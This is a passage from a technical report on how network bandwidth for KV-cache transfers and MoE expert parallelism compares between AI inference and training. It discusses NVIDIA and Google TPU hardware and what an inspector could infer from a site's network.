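The third column overstates the bandwidth the other two models need, because they could not process prompts at DeepSeek's rate on the same GPUs. Zhao and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.1 405B needs almost ten times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3, and Qwen-2.5 72B about 1.6 times as much. The last column lowers their input rates accordingly, assuming equal efficiency and the same share of cache hits. At these rates, Llama causes less traffic than DeepSeek despite its larger cache, because the GPUs take so much longer to produce that cache.

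DeepSeek's servers were also running below their limit. LMSYS notes that a prefill server in DeepSeek's performance profile computes 62,713 tokens per second, about twice the production rate. At that speed and the same cache hit rate, the transfer would use about 10 Gb/s per GPU.

The averages for decode are similar. Atlas Cloud reports 14,800 output tokens per second per server. If each request has a 4,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, a server starts about 15 answers per second and receives 4.2 Gb/s per GPU. With 100-token answers and the same output rate, it would need 42 Gb/s per GPU.

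Mitra and colleagues conclude from their simulations of DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as V3, that the bandwidth already installed in data centers is enough for these transfers. R1 is a favorable case because its cache is small, and they assumed that each layer's part of the cache is sent as soon as it is ready.

### Long conversations and coding agents

Demand is more uneven than these averages show. A service that promises a quick first token has to move each cache within a fraction of a second, even if its NICs are idle most of the time. For one application in a production trace from Alibaba, Yoon and Yu found that the hourly average transfer time over a week was typically 1.10 times the prefill time, so the transfers could not have run entirely during the computation.

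Coding agents make the problem much worse. An agent is a model that works through a task in many turns, running commands and reading the results, and each turn adds a little text to a long history. In a trace of 4,300 coding sessions that Yoon and Yu use, the median turn has a history of 66,700 tokens and only 1,100 new ones. Prefill computes just the new tokens, but if the turn goes to a decode server that doesn't hold the earlier part of the cache, the network has to carry the whole cache.

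For Llama-3.1 70B, that is about 22 gigabytes, and prefill on four H100 GPUs takes only 176 milliseconds. Yoon and Yu estimate that the median such turn needs 28.6 GB/s per GPU, or 229 Gb/s, more than forty times the DeepSeek average. A 400 Gb/s NIC can just meet this demand, since they assume it delivers 360 Gb/s in practice. If each GPU had only half of its 400 Gb/s, the median turn would wait another 67 milliseconds for its first token, and the transfer would account for 19% of the average wait. If each GPU had a third, the transfer would account for 31%. For ordinary chat, the transfer's share stays below 0.1%.

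The 229 Gb/s is the rate needed while prefill is running, not a daily average, so it bears on how much bandwidth an operator installs. The rate also depends on the operator's software. Yoon and Yu estimate that if a service kept each session on the same decode server, the cache would have to move for only 7.6% of turns. The choice of network made almost no difference to their results in that case. But keeping sessions in place can overload some servers, so services such as DeepSeek's choose servers by load.

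Storing each cached number in 1 byte instead of 2 would cut the 19% share to 5%. A model with DeepSeek-V3's attention would need about a fifth as much data per token as the 70B model. The very high demand therefore comes from long histories, large caches and frequent moves together, and an operator can change at least two of these.

### Shared stores of KV caches

Keeping the caches of many long conversations takes more memory than the accelerators have. *Mooncake* (2024) describes how Moonshot AI builds a shared store from the CPU memory, solid-state drives and fast network of its GPU cluster. Any prefill server can fetch the cache for the beginning of a conversation from the store instead of computing it again. This adds network traffic, because the cache travels to the prefill server before going on to the decode server.

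*DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later system from DeepSeek and two universities, moved the cache to solid-state drives because agents' histories had outgrown memory. In the paper's longest set of traces, agents average 157 turns, with a mean history of 32,700 tokens and 429 new tokens per turn, so the service can reuse 98.7% of the input. DeepSeek-V3.2 must then load about 22 gigabytes of cache for every petaflop (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations) of computation. A GPU that sustained 0.4 petaflops per second would need about 70 Gb/s from storage.

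The servers in the study have one 400 Gb/s storage NIC for eight GPUs, or 50 Gb/s per GPU. The back-end network is separate and has eight 400 Gb/s NICs per server. In the usual arrangement, the prefill servers' storage NICs are saturated while the decode servers' storage NICs are mostly idle. DualPath reads some caches through the decode servers and passes them to the prefill servers over the back-end network. This raised throughput by a factor of up to 1.87 for offline work and 1.96 on average for live requests.

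DualPath moves storage traffic onto the back-end network, which an inspector might associate with training, but it uses existing capacity. Wu and colleagues reserve about 99% of the back-end bandwidth for the model's own communication, such as expert traffic, and let KV-cache transfers use whatever bandwidth is idle. Their formulas imply that, with two prefill servers for every four decode servers, saturated storage NICs would add at most 150 Gb/s in one direction to any back-end NIC, including copies that never leave the server.

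Faster chips will increase the load on the network, because a chip that computes prefill twice as fast also produces KV cache twice as fast, and the network has half as long to move it. Wu and colleagues calculate that the ratio of data bandwidth to arithmetic speed fell by a factor of 14.4 between NVIDIA's Ampere and Blackwell generations.

### Smaller caches and transfers between data centers

Model designers have strong reasons to shrink the cache, since it also fills the accelerators' memory. Many recent models use hybrid attention, in which only a few layers keep keys and values for the whole text. The other layers keep a fixed-size summary or only the most recent tokens. *Prefill-as-a-Service* compares how fast models produce KV cache with prompts of 32,000 tokens. Eight H200 GPUs produce 4.7 Gb/s when running MiMo-V2-Flash, a hybrid model with 309 billion weights, and 60 Gb/s when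 running MiniMax-M2.5. Ring-2.5-1T, which combines hybrid attention with MLA, produces 2.6 Gb/s, although it has a trillion weights.

Sparse attention has the opposite effect. It lets each token look at only part of the text, which speeds up prefill, but the decode server still needs the whole cache. Wu and colleagues find that DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses sparse attention, loads several times as much cache per unit of arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3.

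If the caches are small enough, prefill and decode can run in different buildings. *Prefill-as-a-Service* models a service with 32 H200 GPUs for prefill in one cluster and 64 slower H20 GPUs in another, joined by a connection of about 100 Gb/s. The service runs an internal hybrid model with a trillion weights. Only requests with more than 19,400 uncached tokens, about half of all requests, go to the H200s. The H20 cluster handles the rest by itself.

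The caches use an average of 13 Gb/s of the connection, or 0.4 Gb/s per prefill GPU. The service handles 54% more requests than one with 96 H20s, though the advantage shrinks to about 15% at equal cost. These results come from a throughput model based on measured prefill times, so bursts in real traffic could require more bandwidth than the average. Even with a large allowance for bursts, this kind of serving could continue under a fairly strict cap on bandwidth between groups of accelerators.

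Operators with slow networks can also reduce the amount of data they send. *SmartGen* (2026) proposes sending only selected parts of the cache, and examines a decode server with a single 25 Gb/s port. Software can also compress the cache before sending it. According to results that Yoon and Yu cite, compression saves time only on links slower than about 50 to 110 Gb/s, because on faster links it takes longer than sending the cache uncompressed.

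### How large a network these transfers justify

An operator who separates the phases for ordinary chat has little need for a back-end network to move KV caches. All the averages calculated from DeepSeek's figures would fit within the nominal 100 Gb/s per accelerator that NVIDIA's B300 design provides on the front-end network. But coding agents with a large cache per token and frequent cache transfers between servers can make good use of a 400 Gb/s NIC on every accelerator, so counting NICs cannot rule out that a site only serves models.

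The transfers are a much weaker explanation for a large full-bandwidth domain. Each one goes from one prefill replica to one decode replica, and no other replica has to wait for it. An operator can still divide a site into separate groups, each with its own prefill and decode servers. Joining the groups makes it easier to balance load and share stored caches, but neither requires every accelerator to send at full rate at once.

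Yoon and Yu tested this in simulations of 128 and 256 H100 GPUs, with prefill and decode in separate racks. Networks oversubscribed 2:1 and 3:1 missed more first-token deadlines when switches assigned transfers to paths by a fixed hash, which sometimes sent several large transfers over the same link. When switches chose paths based on congestion, even the 3:1 network met nearly as many deadlines as a non-blocking one. Better routing is feasible because, as *ARK* points out, the software knows the destination and size of each transfer as soon as prefill completes the cache.

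Yoon and Yu estimate that a non-blocking network costs only 27% to 31% more than a 2:1 network, so an operator might buy one for convenience. They also propose a cheaper alternative, in which each GPU's 400 Gb/s NIC connects to an optical switch that joins pairs of ports by redirecting light. Google also uses optical switches in its TPU clusters, so finding them at a site would not show whether the site is used for training or inference.

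The simulations covered only a few hundred GPUs and left out decode computation, so larger services may benefit more from full bandwidth than these results suggest. Still, KV traffic does not in itself require a non-blocking domain of tens of thousands of accelerators. An operator who justified building one solely by KV transfers would need to explain why smaller groups, or an oversubscribed network with good routing, would not be enough.

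## How expert parallelism loads the network during inference

When an operator spreads a large MoE model over several servers, expert traffic is usually the heaviest load that inference puts on the scale-out network. This traffic crosses the network in every MoE layer for every token the model reads or writes, whereas a KV cache usually crosses it once per answer.

### One token in one layer

*Communicate the Change* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement. Every GPU holds its own copy of the attention weights and a few experts from every MoE layer. It also serves its own users and stores their KV caches. In DeepSeek-V3, a token leaves the attention part of a layer as a list of 7,168 numbers on its user's GPU. A small component called the router then scores the layer's 256 experts for this token and selects eight.

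In the dispatch step, the user's GPU sends the list to the GPUs that hold those eight experts. Each copy takes about 7 kilobytes at 1 byte per number. Each selected expert computes a new list of the same length. In the combine step, the new lists are sent back at 2 bytes per number, about 14 kilobytes each, and the user's GPU adds them up, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. A ninth expert, the shared expert, processes every token. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), DeepSeek's service keeps a copy of the shared expert on every GPU, so it causes no network traffic.

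The next layer cannot start until the combine step is complete. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 have routed experts, so every token goes through 116 exchanges, two in each of those 58 layers. If each of the eight experts receives a separate copy, each token generates about 10 megabytes of traffic. The same token adds only 70 kilobytes to the KV cache.

In general, for a model with *L* MoE layers and *d* numbers per token:

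traffic per token = *L* × *m* × *d* × (*b*₁ + *b*₂)

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the bytes per number in dispatch and combine, and *m* is the number of copies that cross the network in each direction. The operator's layout determines *m*. When two of a token's experts are on the same GPU, one copy can serve both. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives the average number of different GPUs that a token reaches when its *k* experts fall at random on *n* GPUs:

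*n* × (1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*)

If each expert is equally likely to be on any GPU, a token sent to eight experts goes to an average of about 6.5 different GPUs in a group of 16, and 7.8 in a group of 144. Adding GPUs beyond that hardly increases the traffic per token, because a token never has more than eight destinations.

As in DeepSeek's training run, GPUs can reduce *m* further by sending one copy to each server and forwarding it within the server. *ExpertPlex* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that this suits prefill, which moves a lot of data. Decode moves far less data per step, so GPUs send each copy directly to its destination to avoid the forwarding delay.

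Liu and colleagues apply the formula to 32 GPUs in four servers, with forwarding and 2-byte numbers in both directions. They assume that every token reaches all three other servers.

| Model | Numbers per token | MoE layers | Network traffic per token | Time to move a 131,072-token prompt's expert traffic at 400 Gb/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 2,048 | 48 | 1.2 MB | 97 ms |
| Qwen3-235B | 4,096 | 94 | 4.6 MB | 379 ms |
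| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 58 | 5.0 MB | 409 ms |

DeepSeek-V3 has almost three times as many weights as Qwen3-235B but causes only slightly more traffic per token, because the number of weights does not appear in the formula.

### Why operators spread experts over many GPUs

One reason is memory. Experts account for 95% to 98% of the weights in three recent MoE models that *ExpertPlex* lists. At 1 byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Newer GPUs have removed this constraint for models of that size. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* guide defaults to a single server with eight H200 GPUs. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* notes that R1's weights fit into two B300 GPUs, which is possible if each weight takes about half a byte.

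Operators who still use a hundred or more GPUs per replica mainly want throughput and speed. Because memory bandwidth limits decode, a GPU works more efficiently if many tokens use each expert at once. Each token uses 8 of 256 experts, so an expert receives on average one token in 32. To give every expert 128 tokens per step, the replica has to process one token from each of 4,096 users together.

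With eight GPUs, each GPU would serve 512 users and store their KV caches alongside 32 experts per layer. With 144 GPUs, each would serve about 28 users and hold two experts per layer. It would have a sixteenth as many expert weights to read, so every step could finish sooner.

The main alternative is tensor parallelism, which splits each expert across all the GPUs. According to vLLM, it suits DeepSeek's models poorly because GPUs would store duplicate copies of the compressed KV cache. *Moebius* (2026) compares the two methods for Qwen3-235B on one server with eight H200s. Tensor parallelism was 1.5 times faster for small batches, and expert parallelism was 1.5 times faster for large ones. The crossover was between 128 and 256 simultaneous requests, so an operator with few users has little reason to spread experts over many servers.

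### How large the groups are

According to Analytics Vidhya, DeepSeek's service used 32 GPUs in four servers for a prefill replica and 144 GPUs for a decode replica. Together, the two use 176 GPUs, the same size as a deployment unit that *ExpertPlex* cites. Another reported unit for DeepSeek-V3 combined 32 prefill GPUs with 320 decode GPUs. LMSYS ran DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s, and an operator has run Kimi K2, a Moonshot AI model with about a trillion weights, on 128 H200s.

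With large groups, one GPU failure can stall the whole unit, and an operator who adds capacity 352 GPUs at a time cannot follow small changes in demand. *ExpertPlex* proposes letting prefill and decode share one set of experts to avoid these problems.

The number of experts per layer also limits the useful size of a group. Once each GPU holds one expert per layer, a larger group mostly adds duplicates of busy experts. The number of experts per layer has risen from 160 in DeepSeek-V2 to 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi K2. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) models a possible successor with 1,152. If developers build such models, decode groups of a thousand accelerators could become reasonable.

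### DeepSeek's calculation of the speed limit

Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast one user could receive an answer if the network were the only constraint. They assume that each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time, and that its 400 Gb/s NIC delivers the full 50 GB/s. They count nine copies per token, including one for the shared expert, and round the length of the list to 7,000 numbers:

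(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

Each GPU alternates between two such batches, so one can use the network while the other computes. At best, computation takes no longer than communication, and a batch needs 2 × 121 = 242 microseconds per layer. Over 61 layers, that is 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens per second for each user.

In this idealized case, the NIC is never idle, so an operator who serves a large MoE model across servers can use all 400 Gb/s, and a faster NIC would give users faster output. Finding one 400 Gb/s NIC per GPU at a site declared for inference is therefore consistent with the declaration.

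The figure of 67 tokens per second depends on the assumed bandwidth and on which traffic is counted. It falls to 54 at 40 GB/s, the bandwidth that Zhao and colleagues treat as realistic elsewhere. It rises to about 80 at full NIC speed if one counts only the 58 layers with routed experts and leaves out the shared expert. DeepSeek-V3 can also guess an extra token and check it in the next step. This raised output speed by a factor of 1.8, but every guessed token adds expert traffic. In long conversations, attention often takes longer than communication, and the network is then no longer the limit.

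Zhao and colleagues repeat the calculation for NVIDIA's GB200 rack, where each GPU has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The two exchanges then take 6.7 microseconds per layer, and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. They describe this figure as purely theoretical and say they have not tested it.

DeepSeek's estimate of tokens per second is probably far too high for current software. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* that with a few tokens per GPU, dispatch and combine together take tens of microseconds per layer, although transferring the data takes less than one. Most of that time is fixed overhead, such as GPUs waiting for each other to confirm that data has arrived. At 20 microseconds per layer instead of 6.7, DeepSeek's formula would give about 410 tokens per second.

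### When bandwidth becomes the limit

Liu and colleagues timed dispatch and combine, without any model computation, on 32 H100 GPUs in four servers, each GPU with a 400 Gb/s NIC. They varied the number of tokens per GPU from 1 to 4,096 and sent 2-byte numbers.

For a model as wide as DeepSeek-V3, dispatching one token took about 65 microseconds, and combining took about 70 to 80. Together, these fixed delays exceed the 121 microseconds that DeepSeek calculated for 32 tokens. Liu and colleagues used software that forwards data inside each server, so routines designed for decode may have shorter fixed delays. Still, a GPU that handles only 32 tokens at a time is unlikely to use its NIC's full bandwidth in practice.

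Dispatch took 184 microseconds for 128 tokens, 344 for 256 and 622 for 512. From 256 tokens upward, the time grew almost in proportion to the data, so bandwidth had become the limit. A narrower model, with 2,048 numbers per token, reached that limit only at 1,024 tokens. Both thresholds correspond to about 4 megabytes of token data per GPU, so the amount of data appears to matter more than the number of tokens. A service that dispatches 1-byte numbers, as DeepSeek's does, should therefore reach the threshold at about 512 tokens instead of 256.

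Prefill processes thousands of tokens per GPU at a time, well above these thresholds. With 4,096 tokens per GPU, Liu and colleagues measured about 290 Gb/s for dispatch in the narrower model. With the same number of tokens per GPU, Zhao and colleagues reached more than 320 Gb/s in tests on 16 to 128 GPUs, which they describe as nearly saturating the NIC.

Decode is closer to the threshold. Users wait for every step, so operators keep the batch to a few hundred tokens per GPU, as Li and colleagues note. They cite DeepSeek's service for a smaller model, V4.1-Flash, which gives each user about 250 tokens per second. In each step, a GPU handles 64 requests with one current and three guessed tokens each, or 256 tokens in total.

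In complete serving runs of Qwen3-30B, communication took 48% to 57% of prefill time. It took 19% of decode time with 32 requests per GPU and 41% with 512. These runs used four servers and evenly distributed experts, but real traffic loads some GPUs more heavily than others.

An operator can reduce the bandwidth needed. Liu and colleagues found that sending 1-byte instead of 2-byte numbers raised throughput by 18% without measurably reducing quality. They also modified the model so that GPUs mostly send a compressed difference from an earlier layer instead of the full list. This cut traffic between servers by 58% and raised throughput by 23%, but the average score on 18 benchmarks fell by 3.8 percentage points.

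The modification helped more on slower networks. Over ordinary Ethernet with about 23 Gb/s per server, or 3 Gb/s per GPU, stronger compression raised throughput by a factor of up to 2.4. The unmodified model also ran on this connection, so expert parallelism across servers is possible on a slow network, though inefficient.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes software that overlaps expert communication, computation and memory access within a single GPU program. This shortens the time GPUs spend waiting, but the NICs still carry the same data.

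### Average traffic in serving and training

In production, a DeepSeek decode server produced 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per GPU. Zhao and colleagues write that their online service sends expert traffic entirely through the NICs, to keep the GPU's processing units free for computation. At 10 megabytes per token, each GPU sends roughly 18 GB/s, or 150 Gb/s, on average.

A prefill server computed about 32,200 tokens per second. If its GPUs send one copy per server, as *ExpertPlex* describes, each GPU sends up to 120 Gb/s on average. The table compares these estimates with the one for training the same model and with estimates from the Qwen3-30B runs.

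| Workload | Estimated average expert traffic per GPU |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, training on H800s | Up to 125 Gb/s |
| DeepSeek-V3, prefill in production on H800s | Up to 120 Gb/s |
| DeepSeek-V3, decode in production on H800s | 150 Gb/s |
| Qwen3-30B, prefill on H100s | 150–175 Gb/s |
| Qwen3-30B, decode on H100s, 128 requests per GPU | 27 Gb/s |

The estimates leave out protocol overhead and tokens that the model guesses and then discards, and they could easily be wrong by some tens of percent. But they are close enough to show that serving DeepSeek-V3 loaded each NIC about as heavily as training it. An inspector who measured only the average traffic per GPU in such a cluster could not tell whether it was training or serving the model.

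Serving can also need more bandwidth than these averages. LMSYS reported 22,300 output tokens per second per server, about 50% more than DeepSeek's production rate. At the same traffic per token, each GPU would send about 220 Gb/s. KV-cache transfers add to this traffic. Zhao and colleagues warn that loading caches from CPU memory can compete with expert traffic for the PCIe connection and cause sudden delays.

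### Attention and experts on separate accelerators

Some operators split decode further by running attention and experts on different accelerators. The attention accelerators store the KV caches, and the expert accelerators store most of the weights. Operators can then choose the number and type of accelerators for each part independently. Hadidi cites a report that ByteDance uses this arrangement in production on nearly 10,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform assigns attention to Rubin GPUs and experts to Groq 3 LPX accelerators.

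When attention and experts run on separate groups of accelerators, every token crosses from the attention group to the expert group and back in every MoE layer, which adds up to 116 crossings in DeepSeek-V3. Hadidi modeled four types of future models with a target of 50 milliseconds per token and found that three of them reached 99% of their best performance with 11 to 16 GB/s per attention accelerator. That is about 90 to 130 Gb/s in each direction, which an ordinary 400 Gb/s NIC could handle.

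These results come from a calibrated model, not measurements. Hadidi also found no robust advantage from separating attention and experts when both arrangements used their best group sizes within the same power budget. Separation may therefore remain limited to some operators, but it gives those who adopt it another reason to buy fast NICs for inference.

### Expert traffic stays inside a replica

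All expert traffic for a token stays among the accelerators that hold one copy of the model. The prefill replica sends the KV cache to a decode replica, but the two exchange no expert traffic. A site with 10,000 GPUs could run 56 of the 176-GPU units that DeepSeek's figures imply, and no token's intermediate results would have to pass between units. Doubling the site would double the number of units without changing the traffic inside each one.

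Expert parallelism can explain why an inference site would have a 400 Gb/s NIC on every accelerator and full-bandwidth domains of tens or hundreds of accelerators, but not why it would need a single full-bandwidth domain of 10,000. In training, the standard all-reduce connects all replicas, so the size of the full-bandwidth domain is better evidence than NIC speed of whether a site is for training or inference, though it isn't proof.

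### What rack-scale links change

A rack with 72 GPUs on NVLink can hold an entire replica of most current models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and stores its routed experts at 4 bits per weight, so the model takes up roughly a terabyte. A GB200 rack has about 13 terabytes of GPU memory. Li and colleagues wrote their software for this case, in which dispatch and combine use only NVLink. Each GPU has 900 GB/s of bandwidth inside the rack, nine times what its 800 Gb/s NIC provides.

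If the rack holds the whole replica, expert traffic never reaches the scale-out NICs. Those NICs carry only requests, answers and KV caches, which averaged about 5 Gb/s per GPU at DeepSeek's production rate. Such a site could serve a leading model at full capacity with its back-end network almost idle, so an inspector could not conclude from low network traffic that the accelerators were idle.

Larger groups still send some expert traffic between racks. If an operator spreads 144 GPUs over two racks, about half of a token's eight copies go to the other rack. At DeepSeek's production rate, that would be about 75 Gb/s per GPU. Sending only one copy to the other rack and forwarding it there over NVLink would reduce this to about 18 Gb/s. Faster GPUs would raise both figures because they process more tokens.

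Training with one replica per rack also leaves the NICs carrying mostly gradients, about 30 Gb/s per GPU in the earlier example. Average traffic may therefore distinguish training from ordinary chat better on these systems than on DeepSeek's H800 cluster. The difference in traffic could disappear if the site serves coding agents, because moving their KV caches can take more than 200 Gb/s per GPU during prefill.

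## What vendors and operators install for training and for inference

A company that buys AI servers can start from a design its vendor has already tested, so a site's network may reflect the vendor's catalog more than the owner's plans. NVIDIA's current designs use the same back-end network for training and inference clusters. Google announced separate systems for the two uses in April 2026, so its products are a better guide to what engineers change when a cluster is mainly for inference.

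### NVIDIA's four-number code

NVIDIA's *Key building blocks of Enterprise Reference Architectures* explains the four-number labels on the company's enterprise server designs. The numbers are the counts of CPUs, GPUs and NICs in each server, followed by the back-end bandwidth per GPU in Gb/s. A 2-8-9-400 server has two CPUs, eight GPUs and nine NICs, with 400 Gb/s per GPU.

The number of NICs includes one for the front-end network. In a 2-8-9-400 server, each GPU has its own back-end NIC, and the ninth connects the server to users and storage. A 2-8-5-200 server has four back-end NICs for eight GPUs, so each NIC serves two GPUs and must run at 400 Gb/s to provide 200 Gb/s per GPU. A 2-4-3-200 server has the same ratio, with two back-end NICs for four GPUs. NVIDIA lists its BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7 cards for all three designs. An analyst with purchase records would therefore learn little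 from the type of card and would have to compare the number of cards with the number of GPUs.

NVIDIA names both inference and training as uses for every one of these designs:

- It recommends 2-4-3-200, with H100 NVL or L40S GPUs, for graphics, inference with medium-sized models, training of small models, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset).
- It recommends 2-8-5-200, with H200 NVL or RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, for inference with medium to large models, training and fine-tuning.
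- It recommends 2-8-9-400, with H100, H200 or B200 GPUs on boards that join all eight by NVLink, for inference with models that fill one GPU or a whole server. It also recommends this design for training small to large models, depending on the size of the cluster.

The newest design in the series, 2-8-9-800, uses B300 GPUs. NVIDIA lists inference first among its uses, followed by training, fine-tuning and scientific computing.

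Bandwidth per GPU rises from 200 to 800 Gb/s over the series, but inference remains a recommended use throughout. The faster networks come with newer GPUs and larger models. Another design, 2-2-3-400, pairs two GH200 chips in a server. NVIDIA considers this type of chip ideal for serving a language model from a single server. Serving a model that way needs no back-end network, but the design still provides 400 Gb/s per GPU.

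These are a vendor's recommendations, and NVIDIA earns more when a customer also buys its NICs and switches. They do not show how customers use the clusters. But they make it easy for the owner of an inference site to explain a fast back-end network as part of the standard design.

The clusters in this series are small. The first three designs go up to 32 servers, or at most 256 GPUs. The B300 design has versions with 32, 64 and 128 servers, and the largest has 1,024 GPUs. That is enough for five of DeepSeek's 176-GPU serving units, but Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs.

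### The GB300 rack

NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* describes the company's design for GB300 NVL72 racks, each with 72 GPUs on NVLink, as "optimized for both inference and training use cases". Every GPU has 800 Gb/s of back-end bandwidth, and a non-blocking network joins two, four or eight racks (144 to 576 GPUs).

The same document rates the back-end network as "recommended" for training and "optional" for pure inference. This matches NVIDIA's advice for B300 servers, and it makes sense for a rack that can hold a complete replica of most current models. Without the network, the eight-rack version needs 44 fewer switches and 2,304 fewer cables. A buyer who declares a site for inference but still installs the network may want faster KV cache transfers or the option to train later.

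Without the back-end network, the racks would still be connected through the front-end network. Each compute tray holds four GPUs and has two 400 Gb/s front-end ports, a nominal 200 Gb/s per GPU. Storage and users' requests share this capacity, and NVIDIA connects the two ports to different switches so that the tray stays connected if one switch fails. Even so, 200 Gb/s is several times the 30 Gb/s that gradients needed in the earlier example with one replica per rack. The front-end network would therefore have enough bandwidth for some training, though NVIDIA may not recommend using it that way.

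An inspector could confirm from the cabling that the back-end network is non-blocking. In the eight-rack version, each GPU's 800 Gb/s connection splits into two 400 Gb/s links, one to each of two parallel networks. In total, 1,152 cables connect the GPUs to the leaf switches. Another 1,152 cables of the same speed connect the leaf switches to the spine switches, so the capacity above the leaf switches equals the capacity below them.

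The count is accurate only for the day of the inspection. Each leaf switch could serve three racks, but NVIDIA connects just two, leaving ports free for expansion. For clusters of around 1,024 trays, or 4,096 GPUs, NVIDIA adds a third layer of switches to keep the network non-blocking. In small clusters, NVIDIA merges the front-end and back-end networks to reduce cost and separates their traffic in software, so an inspector might not find a second physical network at a two-rack site.

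### Google's separate systems for training and inference

Google's eighth generation of TPUs began with two chips. TPU 8t is for pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, and TPU 8i is mainly for serving. The two systems are the closest thing to a controlled comparison between training and inference hardware, because one company designed them at the same time, with the same type of CPU and the same software.

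Google's TPU 8t and TPU 8i have the same scale-up bandwidth per chip, 19.2 terabits per second (Tb/s). The TPU 8t figure comes from ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026), and the TPU 8i figure comes from *Our eighth generation TPUs* by Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure.

These links join far more chips in the training pod than in the inference pod. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a training pod of 9,600 chips and an inference pod of up to 1,152, of which up to 1,024 are active. On this evidence, designers optimizing for inference keep the fast links but connect fewer chips.

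The layout of the links also differs. TPU 8t uses a three-dimensional torus, in which data for a distant chip passes through many others. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway around in each dimension, so data needs 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops to reach it. The torus suits the regular exchanges between neighbors in much of training, but it delays tokens sent to an expert that may be on any chip.

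TPU 8i uses a layout called Boardfly to shorten these paths. Four chips form a board, eight boards form a group in which every board connects directly to every other, and optical switches join 36 groups. That gives 4 × 8 × 36 = 1,152 chips, and data needs at most seven hops. Google claims up to 50% lower latency for communication-heavy workloads.

An inference pod of this size is far larger than memory alone would require. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 1,024 of them have about 295 terabytes, enough for nearly 300 copies of a one-terabyte model. The pod is also much larger than Google's previous inference configuration. Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* (2026) compares it with 256 seventh-generation chips, called Ironwood. Ironwood's largest pod has 9,216 chips, 36 times as many, while the largest eighth-generation training pod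 is only about eight times the size of an inference pod. If inference pods keep growing in this way, any fixed limit on chip count will become a weaker test.

### The Virgo network

Google connects chips in different pods through a scale-out network called Virgo. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) describe it in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* as a non-blocking network with two layers of switches that can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about fourteen training pods. According to ITPro, each of these chips has 400 Gb/s of scale-out bandwidth.

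Google says the network can carry 47 petabits per second between its two halves. If that figure counts traffic in both directions, it is about 350 Gb/s per chip, a little below ITPro's number. If it counted only one direction, each chip would have to send about 700 Gb/s, more than a 400 Gb/s connection can carry.

Google's announcements don't give the scale-out bandwidth of TPU 8i or the number of these chips that Virgo can connect. TPU 8i does seem to connect to Virgo, though. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* reports that TPU 8t and TPU 8i share a fabric, and according to ITPro, Google expects Virgo to reduce latency for TPU 8i by 40% compared with Ironwood. Comparing the two chips is therefore informative about pod size, but it doesn't show whether a serving chip needs a slower NIC.

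Google's statements about the purpose of Virgo differ in emphasis. Vahdat writes that Google based its bandwidth targets on what it takes to train models with trillions of weights, while Siman-Tov and Singh describe Virgo as a network for both training and serving. Both can be true if Google sized the network for its most demanding use and then connected everything else to it.

Siman-Tov and Singh also say that Google's separate front-end network, Jupiter, is used in training, where it links sites for very large runs. Google says it can combine more than a million TPUs in one training cluster by using both networks. An inspector who treated all front-end traffic as harmless would overlook the links between those sites.

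### Inference chips that also train

Google intends TPU 8i for post-training, the training that follows pre-training, as well as for serving, according to Gupta and Mugazambi. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, name reinforcement learning as a use for the chip. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. An agreement that classified TPU 8i pods as inference hardware would leave post-training on them unrestricted unless it covered that work separately.

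Pre-training on TPU 8i may also be feasible. At the lowest precision Google lists, it has 80% of TPU 8t's peak arithmetic speed, and Vahdat notes that both chips can run various workloads. The main obstacle would be the bandwidth between pods, but exchanging gradients takes very little of it.

The 671-billion-parameter model in the earlier example has 1,342 gigabytes of gradients. If the chips first sum the gradients within each pod and split the result across 1,024 chips, each chip holds 1.3 gigabytes and sends about 2.6 gigabytes to other pods per step. That averages 2 Gb/s per chip for a 10-second step, and only 21 Gb/s for a 1-second step. The large scale-up domain that makes TPU 8i good at serving MoE models also reduces the scale-out bandwidth that training would need.

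The type of chip also became a weaker clue in November 2026, when Google announced two more systems in the same generation (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the training chip but connects it in the Boardfly layout, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. Google intends it for confidential inference and small-scale training by governments and regulated companies. TPU 8i Max puts two inference chips in one package for work with long texts. Google has not published pod sizes for either system.

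An analyst who knows only that a site bought TPU 8t chips therefore cannot infer that the site has a 9,600-chip torus, or even that the buyer mainly wanted to train. The network layout would still distinguish the two systems, but to see it the analyst would need access to the site or to the order for the complete system.

Google's engineers chose to build these systems, but they don't yet show what is installed in its customers' data centers. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists all four as "coming soon" after the November announcement.

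### Training systems with slower NICs

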